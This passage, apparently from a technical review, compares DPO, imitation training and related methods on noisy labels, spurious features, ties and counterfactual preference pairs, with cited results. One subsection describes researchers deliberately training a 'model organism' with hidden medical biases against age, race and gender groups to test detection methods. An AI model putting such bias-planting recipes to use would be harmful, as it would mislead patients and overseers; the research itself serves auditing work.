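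A cleaner split also makes the training easier to reverse. Im and Li trained models on a persona with DPO, then swapped the labels and trained them again. The loss fell much faster than when they trained the original Llama-2-7B on the same swapped labels, because DPO's wider separation between the two groups of vectors is just as useful for learning the opposite answers. They saw a similar effect with HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, where the early steps of reversed training undid most of the earlier alignment.

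### When some of the labels are wrong

The results so far assume correct labels, but real labels are often wrong. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are incorrect. Their equation gives a first idea of the effect. A pair with swapped labels has an overlap of −2 instead of 2, so if a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong, the average push at the start of training is $1-2\varepsilon$ times what it would be with clean labels. It still points in the right direction as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. With 10% wrong labels, 80% of the push remains, with 25% half remains, with 40% a fifth, and with 50% none.

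Im and Li turn this into a theorem in their paper on noisy feedback, which covers DPO, IPO and SLiC. They model the internal vectors of the two groups as clouds on a sphere with a concentration $\gamma$, which is higher when a cloud is tighter, and again train for a limited number of steps. If the clouds are far enough apart and the share of wrong labels stays below a limit that approaches 50% as the dataset grows, the error on new pairs is at most a constant times

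$$e^{-d\gamma^2/(5(2+\gamma))}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 512 dimensions this expression is 0.47 at $\gamma=1/8$ and 0.00004 at $\gamma=1/2$, so a moderate difference in tightness decides whether the guarantee is worth anything. For loose clouds, the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2)$. By that measure, 25% wrong labels call for about four times as much data as clean labels, and 40% for about 25 times as much.

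The limit on training steps matters because the gradient weight is largest for pairs with negative margins, and once the model has learned the general pattern, those tend to be the wrongly labelled ones. With enough freedom and training time, a model can fit these pairs too, which is the overfitting that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe.

Im and Li tested the theory on persona data by swapping 0 to 50% of the labels and holding back a tenth of the statements for testing. They compared "willingness to make acausal trades", whose two groups of statements are far apart in the model's internal vectors, with "desire to remove safety precautions", whose groups are closer together. As they swapped more labels, accuracy on acausal trades stayed steady at first and then fell steeply towards 50%, while accuracy on safety precautions began to fall earlier. The pattern was similar for all three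 losses.

The distance between the two group averages depends on the model as well as the data. For "desire to remove safety precautions", it was 3.3 in Llama-3.2-3B, 5.1 in Llama-3.1-8B and 7.2 in the instruction-tuned version of the 8B model. The models with larger distances were also more robust to wrong labels. Im and Li recommend measuring this distance in the model to be trained before training begins, and switching to a noise-resistant variant of DPO if the distance is small.

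## Deciding whether to train on pairs or on good answers alone

If unwanted answers become rarer because of the contrast between good and bad answers, training on pairs should work better than imitating the same good answers alone. But someone has to write, collect or generate the bad answer in every pair.

### One imitation step on the office question

Take the model with free scores from the previous section, which starts at 0.60 for the stereotyped answer, 0.30 for "cannot tell" and 0.10 for the reversed answer. One SFT step of size 1 on "cannot tell" changes the scores by

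$$\Delta s(y_w)=1-\pi(y_w),\qquad \Delta s(y)=-\pi(y)\ \text{ for every other answer}$$

The score for "cannot tell" therefore rises by 0.70, while the stereotyped answer's score falls by 0.60 and the reversed answer's by 0.10. The table compares the resulting probabilities with those from the DPO steps in the previous section.

| | Stereotyped | "Cannot tell" | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
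| 1 imitation step | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| 5 imitation steps | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| 1 DPO step | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| 5 DPO steps | 0.0001 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The step sizes are arbitrary, so the table doesn't show which method is faster. The methods do differ in how they lower the probability of the stereotyped answer. Imitation lowers it only as a by-product of raising "cannot tell", and in proportion to its current value, so the effect weakens as the stereotyped answer becomes rarer. With small steps, imitation can bring the two wrong answers closer to equal probability, but it can't make the stereotyped answer rarer than the reversed one.

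The choice between pairs and good answers alone matters most for bad answers that are already uncommon. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 1% for the stereotyped answer, 89% for "cannot tell" and 10% for the reversed answer. From there, one imitation step on good answers alone reduces the stereotyped answer to 0.9%, while one DPO step on pairs reduces it to 0.15%.

One advantage of imitation over training on pairs is that it lowers the probability of every other answer, including those that nobody thought to put in a pair. In the earlier example, one DPO step raised the probability of the reversed answer from 0.30 to 0.38, whereas one imitation step lowers it from 0.30 to 0.28.

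### When the model writes the rejected answers

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) finds that training on pairs is almost the same as imitation when the developer fixes the chosen answers in advance and the model being trained writes a new rejected answer for each pair.

In the office example, the model would write the stereotyped answer 60% of the time, "cannot tell" 30% of the time and the reversed answer 10% of the time. If each DPO step again moves scores by 1, the rejected answers lower these three scores by 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 on average, while the chosen answers raise the score of "cannot tell" by 1. The net changes are −0.60, +0.70 and −0.10, the same as in the imitation step.

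This works for any model, because the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, averaged over answers the model itself writes, is always zero. If all pairs have the same weight, the rejected halves cancel out. Pan and colleagues prove that for small $\beta$

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

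which is the imitation loss plus a mild penalty for drifting from the reference model. The approximation requires the weight of each pair to stay near one half, so it becomes less accurate as margins grow.

With a fixed set of rejected answers, contrast can go further than imitation. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions of the chosen and rejected answers, and suppose the developer draws the two halves of each pair independently. Pan and colleagues show that the policy with the lowest DPO loss is then

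$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\Big(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\Big)^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

If the rejected answers come from the reference model and $\beta=1$, this is $\pi_w$, which is also the target distribution for imitation. Pan and colleagues therefore argue that the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can achieve.

But under the same formula with a smaller $\beta$, contrast can remove a flaw that the good answers still contain, provided that the bad answers contain more of it. Suppose 20% of the "good" answers to the office item are stereotyped, 70% are "cannot tell" and 10% are reversed. A model that imitates them perfectly gives the stereotyped answer 20% of the time. With rejected answers from the reference model and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy under DPO almost never gives it, because the stereotyped answer is a third as common among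 the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, and the formula raises that ratio to the tenth power. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum.

### The same good answers with and without bad ones

Pan and colleagues tested their theory on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already trained with supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt, they collected five answers and ranked them with a separate reward model. The table shows results for about 41,600 prompts from UltraFeedback, with the same best answers in every training run. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to those of a fixed competitor, corrected for length. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and IFEval tests whether it follows precise instructions.

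| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 46.8 | 74.3 |
| Imitation of the best answers | 35.8 | 57.1 | 74.1 |
| DPO, model writes the rejected answers | 37.6 | 58.0 | 74.5 |
| DPO, worst answers as rejected | 36.5 | 62.2 | 77.4 |

As the theorem predicts, DPO with rejected answers from the model itself gives nearly the same results as imitation. Imitation alone also produces most of the gain on AlpacaEval 2. Of these tests, TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring an unwanted pattern. The fixed worst answers make a clearer difference there, adding five points over imitation, but they add only 1.5 points on a smaller dataset of 4,603 prompts.

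The quality of the chosen answers mattered more than that of the rejected ones. When the best of the five answers was always the chosen one, the AlpacaEval 2 score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 whichever of the other four was rejected. When the worst was always rejected, the score rose from 25.8 to 36.5 as the chosen answer improved. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen answers identical and replaced the rejected ones with worse ones, which added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. However, these scores mostly measure general quality, and a rejected answer that contributes little to it might still be important for suppressing a particular fault.

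Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, found a much larger benefit from contrast. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, not yet trained as an assistant, to imitate the good answers in UltraFeedback, and it scored 6.7 on AlpacaEval 2. After further training with DPO on pairs from the same dataset, it scored 23.4. Some of the gain may come from the extra training, but answer quality probably explains more of the difference from Pan and colleagues' result. Pan and colleagues used a strong reward model to pick the best answers from an enlarged pool, so imitating those answers could improve the model more.

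Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared eight methods that use bad answers. Four of them, including DPO, train on the difference between the scores of the two answers in a pair. The other four raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected answer's score separately. On ArenaHard, a test with difficult prompts, the 8B model scored between 19.0 and 21.5 with the methods that use the difference and between 13.5 and 17.3 with the others. This suggests that comparing the two answers helps beyond just including bad ones. With a 3B model, the two groups were much closer.

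### A case where DPO fails and imitation works

Code completion gives the opposite result. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop small models from inventing functions, parameters, variables and imports when they fill a gap in a program. They built 100,000 pairs, in which the chosen answer was the line the developer had written and the rejected answer was a plausible but wrong version from a stronger model. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder in two sizes with SFT, DPO and ORPO. ORPO adds a contrast term to the imitation loss and has no reference model. The table shows how often each model reproduced the developer's line exactly on 1,950 test items.

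| Model | Untrained | SFT | ORPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.9% | 58.7% | 59.7% | 13.3% |
| 7B | 42.9% | 61.7% | 62.4% | 24.2% |

SFT's training data did not include the invented names, yet it did about as well as ORPO, whose data did. DPO was trained on the same pairs as ORPO but scored far below the untrained model. Erfanian and colleagues attribute this to DPO's tendency to keep writing past the end of the gap. That can explain only a small part of the drop on this test, because cutting the 7B model's output to the right number of lines raised its score from 24.2% to just 25.8%.

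Another possible cause is likelihood displacement. The two answers in a pair often differ by a single name, so when DPO lowers the probability of the wrong line, it may also lower the probability of the code the two lines share. The imitation term in ORPO counteracts this. The paper does not report $\beta$ for the DPO runs, so a poor setting may also have contributed.

Erfanian and colleagues found that bad answers can help a developer choose which good answers to train on, even if the training doesn't contrast the two. They had three judge models label each invented completion as correct or incorrect, and rated a gap as harder when more of the models wrongly labeled its completion correct. SFT on 5,000 developer-written lines from easy gaps gave a score of 32.7%, while the same number of lines from medium or hard gaps gave 37.4% and 37.7%, respectively.

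Imitation also taught the 3B model to write short completions everywhere, because the target completions were short, usually a single line. On a separate test that required several lines, the model's score fell from 27.1% to 11.0% after SFT and to 9.3% after ORPO, but only to 19.5% after DPO. Imitation teaches a model everything the good answers have in common, including properties that have nothing to do with why they are good.

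### Installing a bias on purpose

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) compared the methods on a task much closer to the office example, but in reverse. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so they can test methods for finding it. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer multiple-choice medical questions with one of three biases: aggressive treatment for young patients, low doses for Asian patients, or a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women.

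The training data for each bias contained 1,500 cases with a patient from the targeted group and 500 with a patient from another group. SFT trained the model to imitate the biased answer in the first set and the original answer in the second. DPO used the same targets as chosen answers, and in the second set it used the biased answer as the rejected one. A run counted as successful only if the model gave the biased answer often enough for targeted patients and rarely enough for others, so the model had to learn the boundary between the two groups. The table also shows how much of the original model's accuracy on general medical questions the successful models kept.

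| | Age | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful SFT runs | 9 of 36 | 7 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Successful DPO runs | 8 of 36 | 14 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Medical accuracy kept, SFT | 74% | 89% | 79% |
| Medical accuracy kept, DPO | 88% | 99% | 96% |

Training on pairs was more reliable for two of the three biases and did less damage for all three. This supports the idea that contrast helps a model learn when to give an answer, although the answer taught here was wrong.

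Holding the model closer to where it started doesn't explain DPO's advantage over SFT in medical accuracy. When Wang, Bau and Wallace added a KL penalty for drift to SFT, medical accuracy changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, while DPO's advantage was several times larger. The penalty did make the age and race biases easier to install, with three successes instead of one for each. The SFT runs used learning rates up to ten times higher than the DPO runs, because the two methods work in different ranges, and this may account for some of the damage.

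The DPO loss in this experiment included an imitation term for the chosen answer. Removing that term reduced the number of successful runs from two to one out of 12 for age, from five to none out of six for race, and from six to one out of six for gender. In the race runs without it, 70% of the responses contained no readable answer. Some models repeated a single token, while others wrote normally but had not learned the bias. The result therefore favours combining contrast with imitation over using imitation alone, but gives little support for DPO by itself.

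### How the methods react to spurious features

Contrast might also make a model more sensitive to spurious features, since anything that separates the chosen from the rejected answers can lower the loss. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted such features in nine datasets and trained three Llama models on each. They compared SFT and DPO with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which learns from individual answers labelled good or bad. Each dataset had one version with the spurious feature in 10% of the examples and another with it in 90%. The table shows the three models' average accuracy on normal test questions, at 10% and then at 90%.

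| Task and planted feature | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, good answers contain certain words | 55 → 57 | 78 → 78 | 80 → 81 |
| Maths, good answers lie between 1 and 5 | 54 → 64 | 79 → 78 | 80 → 75 |
| Questions on a text, good answers contain a date | 40 → 42 | 31 → 30 | 30 → 32 |
| Questions on a text, answer comes late in the text | 44 → 32 | 31 → 30 | 30 → 29 |
| Questions on a text, good answer is always "no answer" | 47 → 11 | 31 → 28 | 31 → 20 |

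The last row is the most relevant to the office item, because a dataset in which "cannot tell" is always the good answer has the same defect. In that row, SFT lost more than three quarters of its accuracy, while DPO lost only a few points. This fits how SFT works, since every example it imitates directly raises the probability of "no answer".

It is less clear that DPO resisted the spurious features. Its accuracy on questions about a text stayed near 30% in every condition, but that could also be because DPO barely changed the models. SFT made three passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO made one pass at 0.000003. Shuieh and colleagues did not report scores for the untrained models, so we can't tell robustness from weak training. The same problem affects comparisons of absolute scores, including DPO's large lead in maths.

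### What the rejected half contributes during training

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, measure when in training the rejected answers matter, which comparing finished models cannot show. They use a four-step method they call endpoint probing. Negative learning is their term for any part of a loss that lowers the probability of selected outputs.

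1. Train the model to the end and let it answer prompts that were not in the training data. These answers are the endpoints.
2. Return to each saved checkpoint and compute the gradient of the endpoint loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$, the average of $-\log\pi_\theta$ over the endpoints.
3. At the same checkpoint, split the DPO loss into a half that raises the chosen answers and a half that lowers the rejected ones, and compute the gradient of each.
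4. Take the dot product $\delta=\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}$ for each half. If it is positive, a small step on that half makes the final model's answers more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

Because gradients add, the scores of the two halves sum to the score of the whole loss. Wang and colleagues also took actual training steps, and the scores predicted the change in the endpoint loss almost perfectly.

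In the office example, the endpoint is "cannot tell". Leaving aside the weight that both halves share, the chosen half scores 0.86 at the start of training and the rejected half 0.44, so the rejected half supplies about a third of the push. After two DPO steps, the scores are 0.009 and 0.101, and the rejected half supplies more than nine tenths, because the chosen answer is already so likely that raising its probability further gains little.

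Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with SFT, then with DPO on UltraFeedback. On new UltraFeedback prompts, most of the change came from the chosen half throughout, and the rejected half had no clear effect on the direction of training. On helpfulness prompts from HH-RLHF, which were outside the training distribution, the chosen half at first moved the model towards its final answers and the rejected half moved it away. Later in training, these effects reversed. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar change. Free scores would predict a late reversal on the trained prompt itself, so they do not explain why it appeared only on less familiar prompts.

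A half of the loss that pushes away from the endpoints can still be useful. When Wang and colleagues removed the rejected half early in training, or the chosen half late in training, the model's answers won fewer comparisons. They interpret the opposing half as restraining the other. They tried a version of DPO that starts with only the chosen half and gradually shifts all the weight to the rejected half. It beat standard DPO on all three models they tested, including Llama3-8B.

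Other methods behaved differently. A method that only lowers the probability of unwanted answers pushed towards the endpoints at every checkpoint. In PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that train on the model's own scored answers, the negative half consistently pushed away from the endpoints.

This is qualified support for the claim that contrast drives generalisation. The rejected answers do seem to shape what a DPO-trained model writes on some new prompts, but only after the chosen answers have had their effect, and a short run might end before then. The new prompts were also requests for help, much like those in UltraFeedback. Most importantly, an endpoint is whatever the final model writes, good or bad. A positive score therefore shows that the rejected answers helped to produce the final answers, but not that those final answers contain less of the unwanted pattern.

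### Which choice has better support

Training on good answers alone is better supported when the good answers are excellent, the output must match an exact form, or the possible bad answers are too varied to collect. It is also the natural choice when the only available bad answers are fresh samples from the model itself and $\beta$ is small, because the pairs then add little. The good answers need to be varied, though, because the model will copy whatever they have in common.

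The evidence favors training on pairs when the good answers still contain some of the fault, or when the fault is specific and already rare. Pairs also do better when the right answer depends on a detail of the prompt, as in the medical experiment and in the source-reliability experiment, where SFT did not produce a threshold. In *BiasFreeBench*, pairs also beat imitation in most comparisons.

The evidence favours some imitation before or alongside training on pairs. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that about 10% of a large SFT dataset, or some 20,000 conversations, was enough for later preference training to reach at least 95% of its full score. How to combine the two is less settled. The medical models needed an imitation term in the DPO loss, possibly because they had no earlier stage in which to learn the target answers. Gorbatovski and colleagues did use a separate SFT stage, and keeping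 an imitation term in ORPO after it lowered their AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.1 to 13.4.

Anyone with a set of pairs can compare training on the pairs with training on the good answers alone, because the chosen answers already form an imitation dataset. A fair test starts both runs from the same model and tunes the learning rate separately for each. If the two trained models produce the unwanted answer equally often, the rejected answers have added nothing that the test can detect.

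## Building pairs that separate the right thing

A preference pair has a single label, but its two answers usually differ in many ways. The chosen answer to the office question might be correct, hedged and long, while the rejected one is wrong, definite and short. DPO can train the model toward any of these differences, whether or not that difference made the chosen answer better. *DCRM* (2025), a paper on measuring the quality of preference pairs, compared what models wrote before and after training. It found that the more prominent a difference between chosen and rejected answers was in the training data, the more it showed up in the trained model's answers.

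### What a model can learn from the office pair

For a log-linear policy, DPO is logistic regression on feature differences. In this example, each answer has three features: whether it fits the evidence, whether it hedges, and its length (1 for short, 3 for long). The table shows the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's for two versions of the office text. In the second version, the jogger missed every deadline and the wheelchair user met them all.

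| Chosen over rejected | Fits the evidence | Hedges | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence: long "cannot tell" over "the jogger" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Evidence: "the wheelchair user" over long "cannot tell" | 1 | −1 | −2 |

Training on the first pair alone moves the three weights in the proportions 1:1:2. If that brings the first pair's margin to 0.6, the second pair's margin becomes $0.6\times(1-1-4)/(1+1+4)=-0.4$. At $\beta=0.1$, the odds of the right answer on the second text are then about 55 times lower than before training. The model has mostly learned to write long hedges, so it now hedges more even when the text settles the question.

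If the developer trains on both pairs equally, their effects on hedging and length cancel, and only the weight on fitting the evidence grows. Shortening the "cannot tell" answer in the first pair would remove the difference in length but not the difference in hedging.

### Length and format in real preference data

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured the average length of preferred and other answers in four preference datasets.

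| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Arena | People | 192 words | 160 words |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 words | 239 words |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 words | 175 words |
| RLHFlow-Preference | Mixed | 167 words | 140 words |

Longer answers may often be better, so these gaps don't prove that length itself caused the preferences. For a stricter test, Zhang and colleagues removed one kind of formatting from answers that had it and left the rest unchanged. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 87% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

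A few biased pairs are enough to give a model such a preference. The same team removed every sample with a given type of formatting from a dataset, then added pairs in which only the preferred answer had it. When list pairs made up 0.7% of the data, a reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. The same share of bold pairs raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. Since that preference started at 57.5%, filtering had not fully removed it. The team also used four of these reward models to label DPO pairs. All four language models trained on those pairs used bold text and lists more than the model they started from, including the one whose reward model had seen only filtered data.

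The source of the answers can introduce a bias too. Some developers avoid the cost of labelling by having a large model write every chosen answer and a smaller model from the same family write every rejected one. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how much any yes-or-no feature then gives away about the label. If the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the large model's answers and $p_r$ of the small model's, someone who sees only that feature can pick the chosen answer with accuracy

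$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

For example, if the large model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the small one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen answer 75% of the time. A larger dataset from the same two models has the same problem.

When two Qwen3 models wrote the answers, the chosen answer was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in a dataset with answers from many models and labels from a judge model. Two OLMo 2 models wrote answers of nearly equal length, but their formatting differed. On maths problems, a classifier that used only style features, such as bold text, reached an AUROC of 83%, and for another pair of models it reached 100%. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, so guessing would score 50%.

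These biases seem to affect the result. When Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B on the many-model dataset, it gained 4.8 points on average over four benchmarks, but it lost 0.1 points on average with the two-model datasets. The datasets also differed in who chose the better answer, so the researchers ran another test with nine models as writers and no judge. Three of the four models they trained had higher average scores with nine writers than with two, though the gains were smaller than with the judged data.

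### How spurious features get their weight

Moya and colleagues give the most complete theory of this problem. They divide features into causal ones, which make an answer better, and spurious ones, which only correlate with better answers in the training data. Changing only a spurious feature would not change which answer people prefer.

The theory averages over the training pairs to get the mean feature difference, $\mu=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi]$, and the matrix of second moments, $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}]$. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are the average squares of each feature difference, and the other entries are the average products of the differences in two features.

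Write $\tilde\theta=\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}$ for the change in the feature weights since the start of training. As long as margins are small, the gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ is close to $\tfrac12-\tfrac m4$, so each pair pushes the weights by about

$$\beta\Big(\tfrac12-\tfrac{\beta}{4}\,\tilde\theta\cdot\Delta\phi\Big)\Delta\phi$$

Training settles where the average push is zero, which gives

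$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

Suppose a model has one causal and one spurious feature, which are uncorrelated and each have a second moment of 1. The mean differences are 0.05 for the causal feature and 0.03 for the spurious one, and $\beta=1$. The weights are then $2\times0.05=0.10$ and $2\times0.03=0.06$, so more than a third of the total weight is on the spurious feature. That weight comes from the feature's mean difference, a channel that Moya and colleagues call mean spurious bias.

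The second channel, correlation leakage, works even if the spurious feature is equally common in chosen and rejected answers. Set its mean difference to zero and let the average product of the two feature differences be 0.5. The equations become

$$\tilde\theta_c+0.5\,\tilde\theta_s=0.10,\qquad 0.5\,\tilde\theta_c+\tilde\theta_s=0$$

and their solution is $\tilde\theta_c\approx0.13$ and $\tilde\theta_s\approx-0.07$. The model now has a preference against a feature that showed no average difference at all.

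The two channels can also cancel. If the correlation is the same but the spurious feature's mean difference is 0.025, the spurious feature's weight is exactly zero, because the causal feature already explains why the spurious one is more common in chosen answers. Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weight is nonzero except in special cases like this one. Counting how often a feature appears in chosen answers is therefore a useful warning, but you can't determine from the count alone whether the model will rely on the feature.

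### Why more of the same data doesn't help

A larger sample from the same source gives a more accurate estimate of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, but the solution still contains the spurious weight. That weight does no harm while the spurious feature keeps its relation to quality. In the uncorrelated example, the average margin on new pairs from the same source is $0.10\times0.05+0.06\times0.03=0.0068$. If the relation reverses, so that the worse answers have more of the spurious feature, the average margin falls by more than half, to $0.0050-0.0018=0.0032$.

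Moya and colleagues split the error after such a shift into two parts. The estimation error comes from the limited sample and shrinks as the sample grows. The shift error comes from weights the model would learn even with unlimited data from the old source, so more of that data doesn't remove it. In a simulation with log-linear models, they increased the training set from 200 to 50,000 pairs. Accuracy on pairs from the same source rose a little, while accuracy on pairs with the spurious relation reversed levelled off just below chance. With small neural networks, accuracy on the reversed pairs also levelled off, at about 25%.

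The equilibrium formula is an approximation that fails when margins become large. In some of the simulations, the spurious weights ended up larger than it predicted. The formula is mainly useful for showing which properties of a dataset create the problem.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose fixing this by adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in a spurious feature, with the winner picked at random. For the office question, a tie could pair a one-sentence "cannot tell" with a three-sentence version that has the same content.

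Labelling tied pairs at random has an effect whenever the model already has a preference. Suppose it favours long answers. When the long answer is randomly labelled as rejected, the pair has a negative margin and therefore a larger gradient weight than when the long answer is labelled as preferred. On average, random labels therefore push the preference for length back towards zero. If the model is indifferent to length, the effects of the two possible labels cancel out.

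Ties add nothing to the mean differences in the equilibrium formula because their labels are random, so they add only to the second moment of the spurious feature. Suppose a developer adds one tie for every two ordinary pairs, and the answers in each tie differ by 2 in the spurious feature. The sum of squares per ordinary pair rises from 1 to $1+\tfrac12\times2^2=3$. The spurious weight falls from 0.06 to $0.06/3=0.02$, while the causal weight stays at 0.10. If the spurious relation then reverses, the average margin drops by about a fifth, compared with more than half without the ties.

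If the two features are correlated, ties also move the causal weight towards the value it would have had without the spurious feature.

Ties work only for features that can vary without making an answer better or worse. A developer can make a tie for length, but not for hedging on the office question, because hedging is either right or wrong for any given text. For hedging, the developer needs to use the pair with evidence.

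For a test with a language model, Moya and colleagues generated hotel descriptions. A hotel's real quality depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities. Spurious details, such as the building's age, the size of the lobby and the number of employees, correlated almost perfectly with quality in the training data. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO to pick the better of two hotels, then tested it with the spurious correlation intact, removed and reversed. Ties made up 30% of the data in the runs that used them.

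| Training data | Relation intact | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties, spurious details assigned at random | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| With ties, spurious details follow quality | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |

In the second row, one hotel in each tie had the best possible spurious details and the other had the worst, regardless of which hotel was slightly better. In the third row, the slightly better hotel also got the better spurious details, so the ties did less to counter the old relation. In another set of runs, making 10% of the data ties raised accuracy on reversed pairs by 11 points, and increasing the share to 50% added another 11.

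This is strong evidence for the mechanism, but the task was unusually well controlled. The researchers knew every spurious feature and could change each one without affecting quality. The model also only chose between two hotels, so the test does not show how ties affect free-form writing.

### Choosing which ties to use

Good ties can be expensive to make and train on, and some do almost nothing. If $m$ is the margin the model gives a tie and $d$ is the difference in spurious features, the tie's average push on the spurious weights is

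$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\Big(\frac m2\Big)\,d$$

When the model is indifferent, $m=0$ and there is no push. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, turn this into a selection method:

1. Train a model on the ordinary pairs alone.
2. Calculate its margin on every candidate tie, which requires no gradients.
3. Keep the ties with the largest margins, ignoring the sign.
4. Go back to the starting model and train it on the ordinary pairs plus the selected ties.

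Under the paper's assumptions about the pool of ties, a large margin also makes a tie more likely to push in a useful direction. It doesn't guarantee this, and some individual ties in the log-linear experiments increased reliance on spurious features.

The researchers tried the method on a similar hotel task and on safety comparisons with added emojis. In training, the safe answer usually had more emojis than the unsafe one, and in the test it usually had fewer. With 500 selected ties, accuracy on the reversed test was 92.1% for hotels and 68.4% for emojis. With 500 random ties, it was 74.6% and 59.3%. For hotels, 300 selected ties gave higher accuracy than 750 random ones.

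The method preserves ties but requires an additional training run. It also assumes an existing pool of ties that really are equally good, which is likely to be harder to get with natural text than the extra run.

### When the rejected answer is also right

Some datasets contain unintended ties. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, wanted a Llama-3-8B model to recall more from 265 articles it had already trained on. They used reference answers as the chosen answers and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. A judge model found that the rejected answer was also factually correct in about two thirds of the pairs. Those pairs differed only in style, but DPO still trained the model against the correct rejected answer.

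At the learning rate from the original DPO paper, accuracy on questions about the articles fell from 56.2% to 52.8%, even at the best checkpoint. Lower learning rates brought it back to about 56%, no better than without DPO. Removing the style-only pairs didn't help much either, since the remaining pairs still had the same difference in style.

Yamamoto and Kawahara instead reversed the labels of the style-only pairs and weighted them so that the pushes on style cancel. If one third of the pairs contain a factual difference, each reversed pair gets a weight of one half, because $\tfrac13-\tfrac23\times\tfrac12=0$. Accuracy then reached 59.2% at the best checkpoint and averaged 58.6% over three runs. The effect was larger on questions about facts that change over time. The model scored 0.885 on these before preference training, 0.738 after standard DPO and 0.982 after the corrected version.

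Unlike ties with random labels, reversed pairs cancel the push on style from the first step. But the cancellation depends on how accurately the judge sorts the pairs and on style differing in about the same way in both groups.

### Counterfactual pairs

A developer who knows which feature causes a problem can write pairs that train against it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applies this to reward models, covering length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

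To measure the effect on the reward models, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to add one of these features while changing as little else as possible. The reward models and three people then chose between the two versions, and the models disagreed with the people's majority vote in 39.4% of cases.

To repair the reward models, they looked for training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add the feature, and they paired this rewrite with the original chosen answer, which remained the preferred one. For example, a plain but weak answer about exercise could become a weak answer full of jargon. They then fine-tuned the reward models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary comparisons.

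| Disagreement with people | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average over five features | 39.4% | 32.5% |
| List formatting | 12.6% | 17.3% |
| Flattery | 40.6% | 44.4% |

Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. The average gap between how often models and people preferred the version with the added feature also fell, from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

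Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the worse results for lists and flattery to overcorrection. Before the repair, the models favored lists about as much as people did, and favored flattery less. The new pairs always put the added feature on the losing side, so training on them reduces the model's preference for that feature even when there is no excess to correct. Ties with random labels wouldn't do this, because their effect disappears once the model is indifferent. But indifference isn't always the goal, since people may have good reasons to prefer a list, so it's worth measuring the model's preference before deciding how to correct it.

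These results concern reward models. A DPO policy trained on the same repaired pairs might respond differently, especially when it writes its own answers.

### When the labels leave out what matters

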